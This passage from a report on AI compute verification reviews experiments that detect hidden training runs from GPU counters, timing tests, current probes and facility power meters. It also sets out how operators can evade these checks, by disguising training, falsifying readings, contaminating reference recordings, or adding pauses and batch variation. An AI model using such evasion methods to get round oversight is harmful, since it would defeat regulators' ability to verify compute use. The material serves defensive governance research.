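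Disguises that used several chips were much less successful. The classifier recognised all four families at least 99.6% of the time, even though it had not been trained on them. This matters more for governance than the failures on single chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result to the distinctive traffic that training causes between chips. However, none of their nine counters measures traffic on the fast links between data centre chips, so the classifier must have detected it through its effect on other readings, perhaps the brief drops in power while chips wait for each other. If so, counters that measure the links directly, which Nvidia offers through a separate tool, could do better still.

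### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender, mainly because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore roughly three times as much energy. An evader can spread this energy over a longer period or more chips, or do less training, but can't remove it without removing the backward pass, which the model needs in order to learn. Rahman and Tajdari expect evaders to learn to fool many of the other features in time, which would make the energy-based ones more important.

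Hiding a run therefore takes extra time or chips, and the amount grows with the size of the run. If a disguise left the chips only a quarter of their capacity for real training, the run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 100,000 H100s 29 days would take 116 days, or would need four times as many chips to finish in 29 days. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, the 300,000 extra chips would cost $9 billion. Rahman and Tajdari consider such overheads prohibitive at frontier scale.

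Whether Rahman and Tajdari are right depends on how much capacity a good disguise uses up, and their experiments don't settle this. They leave open how much performance an evader loses when it can study the classifier, the case where detection was weakest. At the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart expected, the same run would take 36 days instead of 29, which would do little to deter a government that wanted the model.

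Hidden training uses energy, but it doesn't follow that a verifier will recognise what the energy was for. The factor of three applies per token, and the verifier would usually have to rely on the operator for the number of tokens. Energy readings can put an upper limit on how much training took place, but the classifier still needs their timing and shape to detect whether any did.

For that kind of accounting, the power counter also has to be accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared it with a smart plug on one desktop computer during 49 workloads. For undisguised work, each additional watt on the chip's counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the two agreed well on average, but individual readings scattered by tens of watts. The plug also measured the power used by the rest of the computer, which the chip's counters don't include. The rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts during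 some of the disguised runs, compared with 68–80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, so a second meter outside the chip could expose disguises that the counters miss.

It is less clear how far this agreement extends to data centre chips. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's NVML documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for two chip generations from the early 2010s. The documentation gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the processor inside the A100. An error of a few per cent hardly affects a classifier looking for patterns. But it could matter a lot to a verifier adding up a year's energy use across 100,000 chips, because 5% of that total is more than half of what a 29-day run would use.

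The energy argument also depends on genuine readings, because falsifying a number takes no extra chips or time. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would help against falsified readings. For now, the results are therefore more useful to a cloud company monitoring its tenants than to a regulator monitoring an operator.

### More detailed profiling

A verifier could also collect far more detail from each chip. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for finding out why code is slow. The tool reports measurements for every kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The number of operations and the amount of data in each multiplication depend on the dimensions of the model's layers, so these measurements contain information about the model's size.

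Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, Wave checks whether a model running inference is at least as large, or at most as large, as someone claims. A customer might want the first check to make sure a cloud company isn't serving a cheaper model than advertised. A regulator might want the second if the rules limit model size. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests on two consumer chips and the H100 in which the claimed size was 25% above or below the real one.

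Collecting this detail slows the workload considerably. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours. They also report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but this isn't comparable with their own 98.2% for recognising training, because Wave's task was to tell model families apart. This slowdown rules out continuous monitoring of a working data centre. It is more tolerable for occasional spot checks, and Wave's tests of minimum model size need only two generated tokens. Detailed profiling also reveals more about the operator's model than power and temperature do, so an operator is likely to resist it more.

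### When neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator may control both the chip and its host computer, so its method doesn't read the counters. The verifier sends the chip a task and measures how long it takes to return the right answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late.

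Monfared and colleagues built four such tests. In one, the chip must find a number that meets a mathematical condition, which it can do only by trial and error. How long this takes depends heavily on luck, so the verifier needs many answers to draw a conclusion. A second test is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, and the time it takes is much more predictable. A third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same specialised circuits that AI models rely on.

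In the fourth test, the verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a new random number, and the chip has to combine it with the stored data in an order that depends on the number. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response, and the two cases were easy to tell apart in 550 measurements.

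The tests responded to real AI work. On a small T4 chip, solving the search puzzles took longer while a language model with 7 billion weights was running, but only a little longer with a model of about 1 billion. On the H100, a model with 72 billion weights left too little memory for the random data, and the memory test detected this. But the workloads run alongside the tests were all inference, so the results don't show whether the tests can distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues also give no rates of false positives or missed activity.

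The tests also interfere with legitimate work. The three based on calculation have to run continuously, which uses extra power and noticeably slows the permitted model. The memory test runs only at random intervals of up to two minutes, so it has little effect on power or speed. However, it reserves 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a standard H100, and a company serving a large model can't spare that much.

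The most natural use of timing tests would be to confirm that chips are idle when the operator says they are. Scher and Thiergart's register of chip-hours depends on claims of this kind, and an idle chip has spare memory. The verifier would still need another way to identify the chip, since timing tests can't distinguish one H100 from another. Rahman and Tajdari see the two approaches as complementary. Theirs yields much more information than timing tests but needs genuine counters, which timing tests don't depend on.

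### From eight chips to a frontier run

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips, all in one machine. Meta's site has 83,000, connected by networks that a single machine doesn't need. In a run of that size, developers may give different chips different layers of the model, so that some wait while others compute, and each chip's readings may look unlike anything in the study. Rahman and Tajdari expect the heavier communication between chips to make large runs even easier to recognise, which is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it.

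The recordings also last only minutes. A month-long run includes hardware failures, restarts, pauses to test the model and regular saves to storage. An operator might also start secret training in the middle of permitted work and stop an hour later. Kimpson argues that only continuous recordings can show how well a detector handles such changes. Short recordings also can't show how false alarms build up, since one unusual but permitted job could trigger the classifier every day for months.

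The false-positive rate comes from a narrow selection of permitted work, with 40 different inference workloads and fewer than 20 non-AI ones. Rahman and Tajdari list several common uses they left out, including data-processing pipelines and inference for many users at once. Leaving out multi-user inference is the more serious gap, because it is the main use of large AI clusters apart from training. A busy chatbot's irregular requests might trigger more false alarms than a test script that runs one model at a time.

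Frontier training also differs from the study's examples. The study's categories of ordinary training do not include reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend long periods generating text. The study did not include the filler arithmetic that Meta runs to keep its power draw steady, which could change the power and utilisation readings that the classifier uses. A classifier without examples of either might fail to recognise a frontier run even if nobody had tried to hide it.

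All the chips were Nvidia models released since 2020, so a verifier would have to start again with the counters on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips. Rahman and Tajdari also built all the disguises in PyTorch, a standard software package for AI, and didn't try writing their own low-level programs for the chip. Large AI companies employ specialists who routinely write such programs, so a dishonest company would have more control over what the counters register.

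## Experiments with external current sensors

A verifier who doesn't trust the operator's counters can measure the chip's electricity supply directly. The current a chip draws changes with the work it is doing, and a probe around the power cable detects these changes. Engineers call this kind of physical trace a side channel. The operator controls the software but can alter the reading only by altering what the chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) and Kimpson (November 2026) tested how much such a probe reveals. Both studies used Nvidia H200 chips hosted by the company Amodo Design.

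### Clamping a probe to the cable

The probe in both experiments was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of coiled wire that closes around a cable without touching the metal inside. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which produces a voltage in the coil. A steady current produces no voltage, and the probe responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, so it records the pattern of the current but not the total power. A verifier would need a second meter to estimate total energy use.

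The chip's own counters, read through NVML, measure several quantities at a slow rate. The probe measures only the current in the cable, but Gargiulo and Kulp recorded it about 10 million times a second. A verifier with access to both could compare them, because an operator who faked the counter readings would have to make them match the timing of the current.

Physical access is the main difficulty. The H200 version used in these experiments is a plug-in card with its own power cable, so a coil is easy to fit. Many AI servers power their chips through a shared circuit board, with no separate cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that precise readings from individual chips may require server makers to add a device between each chip and its power supply. One sensor per rack would need far less equipment but give less precise results.

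Someone also has to guard the probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Operators may fear that the sensors are being used to spy on them, especially because researchers have used similar measurements to work out a model's design. Baker and colleagues suggest an approach borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors would read the sensors' logs only on site, with the operator's staff present, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

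Kimpson and colleagues doubt that many agreements will allow probes this close to the chip, and think meters at the power input of a rack or building are more likely. The two experiments therefore had nearly the best access to a chip's current that a verifier could hope for.

### Five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: updating all the weights, updating a small set of added weights, and collecting gradients from several batches before each update. They recorded each model ten times on each of these four tasks, for a total of 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip. Each of the 930 recordings lasted five seconds.

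Their program reduces each recording to 30 features. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, meaning how the fluctuations divide between low and high frequencies. The other eight describe how the strength of the fluctuations changes over time, such as whether the pattern repeats and how much of the time the strength is low. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current. Two random forests, applied in sequence, then classify the recordings, as in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

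To test the classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp withheld every recording of some models and trained it on the rest. It correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labeling every recording as training would have scored 55%, because training made up 510 of the 930 recordings. The classifier did almost as well on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on the largest class.

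The sensor doesn't need to be especially fast. Almost all of the fluctuation was below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%, and it stayed above 92% at all the rates they tried. For comparison, a music CD holds 44,100 samples a second for each channel.

The choice of permitted work makes the 97% harder to interpret. All the inference recordings were of models processing text as they would a prompt. This made the test demanding, because prompt processing closely resembles the forward pass of training. But the recordings contained no text generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Most of the non-AI workloads were single operations repeated in a loop, whereas a climate model or a physics simulation combines many. The experiment therefore can't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag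 ordinary work in a commercial data centre.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four kinds of disguised training, which ran 28–69% slower than ordinary training. They tested whether a classifier could detect each kind after learning only from the other three. It detected three kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an additional test for the weight update. At those speeds, the 29-day run from the earlier example would take between 40 and 94 days.

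### The dip at the weight update

The weight update at the end of each training step was the clearest sign of training in these recordings. Power drops briefly during the update because the chip spends most of that time moving data instead of calculating.

The matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings from AI chips, shows the forward pass as a short interval of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one.

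During the update, the chip adjusts each weight separately. The widely used update rule AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one based on its past gradients and one on their squares. Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, a paper on saving memory during training, count only about a dozen arithmetic operations per weight. But the gradient, the two averages and the weight itself each take up two bytes, and the chip writes and reads each of them once. This adds up to 16 bytes of memory traffic per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, at the top memory speed they measured on an H200:

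8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 gigabytes

128 gigabytes ÷ 4,252 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.03 seconds

Standard software reached 24% to 61% of that speed, so the update would take about 50 to 125 milliseconds. During this time the chip performs less than one operation per byte, although its matrix circuits could perform well over a hundred. Most of those circuits are idle until data arrives, and *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), a study of AI models' energy use, found that memory operations draw much less power than computation.

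Since the coil can't record a steady level, the dip shows up as a period when the current fluctuates less. Inference has no such dip because it has no weight update. An idle chip's current also fluctuates less, but its fluctuations are mostly fast, while those during an update are mostly slow.

Gargiulo and Kulp used this difference to build their additional test. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording with the typical level, then checks whether slow fluctuations dominate. The test is useful when the update takes up so little of the five seconds that it barely changes the averages the classifier relies on. They set the test's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the tuning recordings, but it did cause some on held-out recordings.

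The dip would probably be much shorter in a frontier run. If 1,000 chips share each copy of a model with a trillion weights, each chip has a billion weights to update, which takes about 4 milliseconds at full memory speed. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, the update would happen only once every nine seconds. The chips would also pause to exchange gradients, and that pause might be easier to see, but an experiment on one chip can't show it.

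### Learning only the declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs examples of training, and it performs better when it also has examples of disguised training. Scher and Thiergart's proposed signature check learns only from declared work. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that used this approach with an external sensor.

A program that learns from examples of only one kind is called a one-class model. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate one example from the others. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies, sets out the standard method. Applied to Kimpson's recordings, it works like this:

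1. Cut the recordings of declared work into five-second windows, describe each window by 25 features, and draw a random sample of windows.
2. Pick one feature at random, then a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. Separate the windows below that value from those above it.
3. Repeat this within each group until every window is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. Build many such trees from different random samples. Kimpson used 500.
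5. Pass a new window down every tree, count the cuts it goes through before it reaches the end of a branch, and average the counts.

Windows of ordinary declared work lie close together, so separating one from its neighbours takes many cuts. An unusual window has few neighbours and reaches the end of a branch sooner. If a branch ends with several windows still together, the program adds an estimate of how many more cuts it would need to separate them.

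The average becomes a score between 0 and 1. With the software's standard sample of 256 windows, the formula is:

score = 2^(−average number of cuts ÷ 10.2)

The 10.2 is the average number of cuts expected in a sample of that size. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes six scores about 0.67. A higher score means the window is less like the declared work.

Kimpson used a second set of declared recordings to set the threshold above which the check flags a window. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceed, which came to 0.629, or just under seven cuts. The reference recording therefore has two parts, one for training the model on what is normal and one for setting the threshold.

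### A day of continuous monitoring

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Other recordings contained open training, non-AI work and five kinds of hidden training. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training, although it had learned from none of them. These windows came from recordings Kimpson used to develop the method, so the results from a separate test day are stronger evidence.

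On that day, the check examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference in the recordings, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and for those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. Changing the alarm rule, or setting the threshold so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of declared windows would exceed it, did not change the number caught.

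The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The chip generated text for less than half an hour and processed no prompts. The absence of alarms while it generated text is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The result therefore shows mainly that an idle chip rarely triggers the monitor, and a regulator can infer little from it about a busy data centre.

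Scher and Thiergart had been unsure how stable signatures would be over time. Text generation changed little over five days, and the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each at the start of a run. Idle chips were less consistent. The check flagged 0.1% of their windows one day and 9% the next. Scores for permitted and prohibited work were also close. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. Only the first few seconds of each text-generation run fell in the overlap, but a small shift in the threshold could matter.

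### When the reference is wrong

The signature check flags a permitted workload as suspicious if inspectors forget to include it in the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When the reference lacked prompt reading, the check flagged all of it. The monitor is then useless until someone corrects the reference, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

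A bad reference can also fail without warning. If the recordings used to set the threshold contain activity that the model hasn't learned as normal, the threshold rises until that activity no longer triggers an alarm, and hidden training may not trigger one either. Kimpson produced this failure by including idle time in the second part of the reference but not the first. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

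The reference could include training by mistake, or because a dishonest operator deliberately ran some while the verifier was recording. Kimpson found that training in either part of the reference can keep the check from raising an alarm when it should. A verifier therefore can't take a lack of alarms as evidence that the monitor works.

Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to witness the recordings and make sure that no training takes place during them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator could use harmless data during the recording to limit what the inspectors see, since a model answering questions about sport should produce much the same current as one answering questions about cybersecurity. Kimpson's experiment doesn't show how inspectors would confirm what the chip was running, because its declared recordings were honest.

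The recordings should also cover several days. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of text generation on one day. These references flagged an average of 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original run.

Finally, the verifier should test the monitor with known training. The working monitor flagged all the open training Kimpson gave it, while the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. But a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so some test runs should be as hard to recognise as the hidden training the verifier fears. Kimpson also recommends testing with declared work that isn't in the reference, to check that permitted activity doesn't set off alarms.

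These precautions make the method somewhat less appealing. The verifier can train the check without examples of hidden training, but still needs such examples to test it. Kimpson likens the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare a warhead with one they believe to be genuine. The difficult part there is establishing that the template is genuine.

### Classifier or signature check

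The two approaches need different knowledge in advance, and their alarms mean different things.

| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs beforehand | Labelled examples of training, inference and other work, preferably including disguised training | Recordings of every kind of declared work |
| Where the examples come from | Usually the verifier's own chips | The operator's chips, during a period of supervised access |
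| What an alarm means | The work looks like training | The work doesn't look like anything declared |
| What happens with a new permitted workload | The classifier may recognise it or mistake it for training | The check raises alarms until the verifier records it |

For comparison, Kimpson ran a classifier on the same recordings. It was trained on data from the monitored chip itself, covering both its declared work and other kinds of hidden training. A verifier could rarely get such data. With this advantage, the classifier also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during the half-hour of text generation, while the signature check raised none. The recording is too short to show that the signature check gives fewer false alarms.

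Classifiers trained on other recordings were less reliable. Kimpson trained two on Gargiulo and Kulp's published data. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one run of hidden training. The two experiments used different equipment settings and workloads, so this isn't a fair comparison of the approaches. But it shows that a classifier can fail on unfamiliar permitted work, and the verifier wouldn't know in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

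An alarm from the signature check is weaker evidence of a violation. During undeclared non-AI work, the check's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. Both results were correct, because the work was undeclared but wasn't training. The check also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, since training and non-AI work scored about the same. Kimpson suggests treating such an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is investigated and may turn out to be an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan.

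This makes the signature check best suited to an operator that runs a few stable workloads on many chips, such as an AI company serving a handful of models. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the world's AI computing to be of this kind. A cloud company whose customers constantly change their software would keep needing new recordings, so a classifier seems more practical there, despite its errors. A verifier could also use the signature check to find departures from the declaration and a classifier to help decide which to investigate first.

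### One chip and a small model

Kimpson's model has 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and it ran on a single chip. Neither experiment included the exchange of gradients between chips. Both used five-second windows, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained at least one complete step. A nine-second step wouldn't fit, so a verifier of a frontier run would need longer windows and new tests of how well they work.

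The declared work was also simple because it came from one model, whereas a large operator may serve many models to a changing number of users. The reference has to include every workload, and Kimpson didn't test how the effort of recording or the number of false alarms grows as the declaration gets longer.

Kimpson didn't adapt the hidden training to evade the detector. A real operator might build a copy of the detector and adjust its training until the copy stopped raising alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed worst against an evader who could study it, and the thin margin between Kimpson's scores is a reason to expect a similar weakness here. Kimpson also left out the kind of disguise that worked best against the classifiers in both earlier studies. The detection rates therefore apply to an operator who hides training but doesn't know how the verifier is looking for it.

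Both experiments recorded only one type of H200 card, so nobody knows how well the results apply to other chips. Kimpson's probe didn't measure the current that the card draws through its slot. The recorder also had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to capture, which may have distorted the readings from the idle chip. Those readings helped set the threshold, so using a different recorder could change it. Kimpson didn't test one probe on several chips at once, which would reduce the number of sensors a data centre needs but would mix the chips' signals.

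## Theory and simulation of power metering

A meter at the power input of a rack or building measures the combined power of many chips, sometimes thousands. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have studied what a verifier could still learn from such a meter if the operator can't tamper with it. In one paper, they find that total energy is a poor measure of how much computation took place. Their other paper shows that the rhythm of the power draw is much better evidence of training, though so far only in simulated data centres.

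### Why energy doesn't give the number of operations

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to divide the total energy by the energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* explains why this doesn't work. A chip's power draw is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is what the chip draws when it isn't calculating. The meter measures only the total, and the operator controls every term that adds up to it. Many operations that each use little energy can use exactly as much in total as fewer operations that each use more.

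A chip uses energy mostly when its transistors switch, so the energy per operation depends on how many of them switch. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers switches more than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying zeros switches very few. The energy also depends on the supply voltage and on how far the numbers travel from memory. The three researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The number format changed it by a factor of 13.5 and the data by a factor of 1.9. The researchers couldn't control the voltage, and they assume it adds a factor of about 1.5.

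### How much work a meter can miss

The paper expresses this uncertainty as a bound, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared work consistent with the power readings, as a share of the work the machine could do in the same period. The calculation assumes that the verifier has confirmed in some other way that the declared work took place. Otherwise an operator could skip the declared work and use all the energy for something else.

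Two things limit how much an operator can hide. One is energy. The verifier doesn't know exactly what the declared work should cost, so it has to accept any total up to the highest that an honest operator could produce. An operator that does the declared work as cheaply as possible can spend the difference on hidden work. The other limit is capacity, because the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of the two allowances. Leaving out the overhead, they are:

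energy allowance = declared work × range of its cost per operation ÷ cost of a hidden operation

spare capacity = 1 − declared work

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A machine could perform 100 operations in some period, and its operator declares 50. A declared operation costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one costs 0.8. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 50 × 1.2 = 60 units. If the operator does the declared work for 50 × 0.8 = 40 units, it has 20 left, which pay for 25 hidden operations. There is room for 50, so energy is the tighter limit:

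β = 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

The operator could therefore use a quarter of the machine's capacity for undeclared work. If the verifier could narrow the range of costs from 0.4 to 0.04 units, β would fall to 0.5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.025.

The result also depends on how busy the machine is, because more declared work can hide more undeclared work but leaves less capacity for it. With the original range of costs, β is highest when declared work fills two thirds of the machine, where both allowances equal one third. The paper reports this highest value because the operator chooses how much work to declare.

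### From 1.16 to 0.059

For the A100, the highest value of β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The 1.16 figure assumes the verifier has checked that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows that work's energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work can use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

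The figure of 1.16 is a worst case in which every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which does no useful work. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and the same total energy, one of which contained extra operations. The most they hid was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16. For comparison, the 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example uses 0.4 of its cluster's capacity. However, the hidden operations in this test used 8-bit arithmetic, which the researchers don't consider a viable way to train a frontier model. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

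A verifier can lower β by learning more about the work. Each row of the table adds to what the verifier knows in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs, from re-running it on its own chips at the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a layer of a real language model | 0.071 |
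| The chips were warm and loaded throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |

The second row is hard to achieve because the supply voltage changes with the clock speed. A verifier that doesn't know the operator's clock speed can't tell how much energy the declared work should have used. In that case β stays at about 1, and re-running the work helps the verifier very little. The paper describes three ways to learn the clock speed, but none is ready for use. The chip could sign its clock readings, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up emissions at the clock frequency.

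The verifier's chips must also behave like the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and the β of 0.34 is based on a difference of about that size. With the larger difference that the paper considers for chips from different vendors, β would be about 0.54. The third row depends on measurements of two versions of a layer from one small language model, and on an assumption about what the operator wants to hide. The verifier can't check that assumption.

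If the 0.059 held for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the cluster could perform up to 5.8 × 10^18 hidden operations per second without contradicting the meter readings. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days, so energy accounting at its best would slow a hidden run but not rule it out. Applying the 0.059 to a cluster is also optimistic, because the researchers measured single A100s through the chip's own energy counter. A meter outside the chips would include cooling and conversion losses, which add uncertainty. The paper gives no β for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose which chips do which work.

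### The rhythm of a training run

Total energy use omits the timing of the power draw, which is more useful. Kimpson and colleagues look for the regular rise and fall in power that lockstep training produces. They had no measurements from a large training site, so they simulated the power draw. For training, they used a model from Ko and Zhu's study of how data centres disturb the grid, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, a cycle lasts about a second, ranging from two thirds of a second to two seconds. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange data. Ko and Zhu chose this frequency because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one per second.

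In each simulated data centre, one main job, either a training run or inference, uses 90% of the AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest in both cases, so the detector has to distinguish the main run from the weaker power rhythms of these smaller jobs.

If the rhythm were perfectly regular, the verifier could calculate how much the power fluctuates at each frequency and look for a spike. But in lockstep training, one overheating chip or congested link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that such faults reduce speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%. As the frequency drifts, the spike spreads out and becomes hard to see. In the simulations, a standard test for a fixed spike found 98% of runs without drift, but only 23% when the frequency typically wandered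 by 0.4 cycles per second.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

Viterbi tracking solves this problem by following the spike from one moment to the next. Engineers developed the method for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves. Kimpson and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
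3. Divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the logarithm. A typical frequency scores about 0, and one ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3.
4. Choose one frequency in each frame to form a path. Add up the scores along the path, and subtract 1 for every step to a neighbouring frequency.
5. Find the path with the highest total and divide the total by 36.

The subtraction in step 4 distinguishes a drifting rhythm from random noise. A real rhythm stays strong as its frequency drifts, so a path that follows it gains more points than it loses. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but at scattered frequencies, so a path through them loses points with each jump. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for declaring training. Of the simulated data centres without a main training run, 1% exceed that threshold.

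There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm discards most of them early. If two paths reach the same frequency in the same frame, they have the same choices from then on, so the program needs to keep only the better one. It can then find the best path with about 18,500 comparisons.

### Detection rates and the meter they need

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every simulated training run when the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less. With the largest drift, 1.5 cycles per second, it detected 96%. A benchmark that used the exact statistics of both simulated workloads detected every run, so a better method could gain at most four percentage points.

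These rates require a meter that takes at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because it smooths away a cycle that lasts one second. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations. Many meters do, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

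This equipment is modest, but existing data centre records are often too coarse to replace it. Ardestani and colleagues report that the power supplies in Meta's racks measure power ten times a second, then average the readings over one second and log the result every few seconds. The verifier would need the original readings or its own meter.

A bigger concern is that some large runs cycle too slowly for the tracker's search range. With DeepSeek's batch size, the 100,000-chip run in the earlier example takes nine seconds per step, or 0.11 cycles per second, and the search starts at 0.3. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A frame now holds 16 one-second cycles. To hold 16 nine-second cycles, it would have to last 144 seconds, and 36 frames would take about 44 minutes, which is short compared with a 29-day run. But other slow changes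 in a data centre's power could then cause false alarms, and the simulations don't cover those lower frequencies.

### Operators who try to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of concealment, each at several strengths. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Adding random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows, and training then took about 2.6 times as long. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most windows, up to 73%.

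A verifier can also combine evidence from multiple five-minute windows. For each window, the program calculates p, the share of windows without a main training run that would score at least as high. It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 ÷ (2√p). An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by about 0.7, while a window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row with p = 0.01, or 25 minutes. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the program raised three false alarms.

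The researchers tested this on 200 simulated runs of each of two forms of extreme work variation. They caught every run of one form within six hours. For the harder-to-detect form, they caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would help little with the rest, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't grow on average, so this test could miss them indefinitely.

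Concealing a run this way doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same computation because some updates combine so much text that each token contributes less. When the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights, the harder-to-detect form needed 93% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same result, and the other form needed 267% more. The 29-day run would therefore take 56 or 106 days, respectively. Better training settings reduced the first figure from 93% to 81%.

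An overhead of this size would deter many developers, though perhaps not a government with chips to spare. The estimate is uncertain because the test model was more than 30,000 times smaller than the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and the overhead depends on how well a model learns from very large batches, which may be different at frontier scale. The researchers also tried only a limited number of schedules, and a determined operator might find one with less overhead.

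### Other loads with a rhythm

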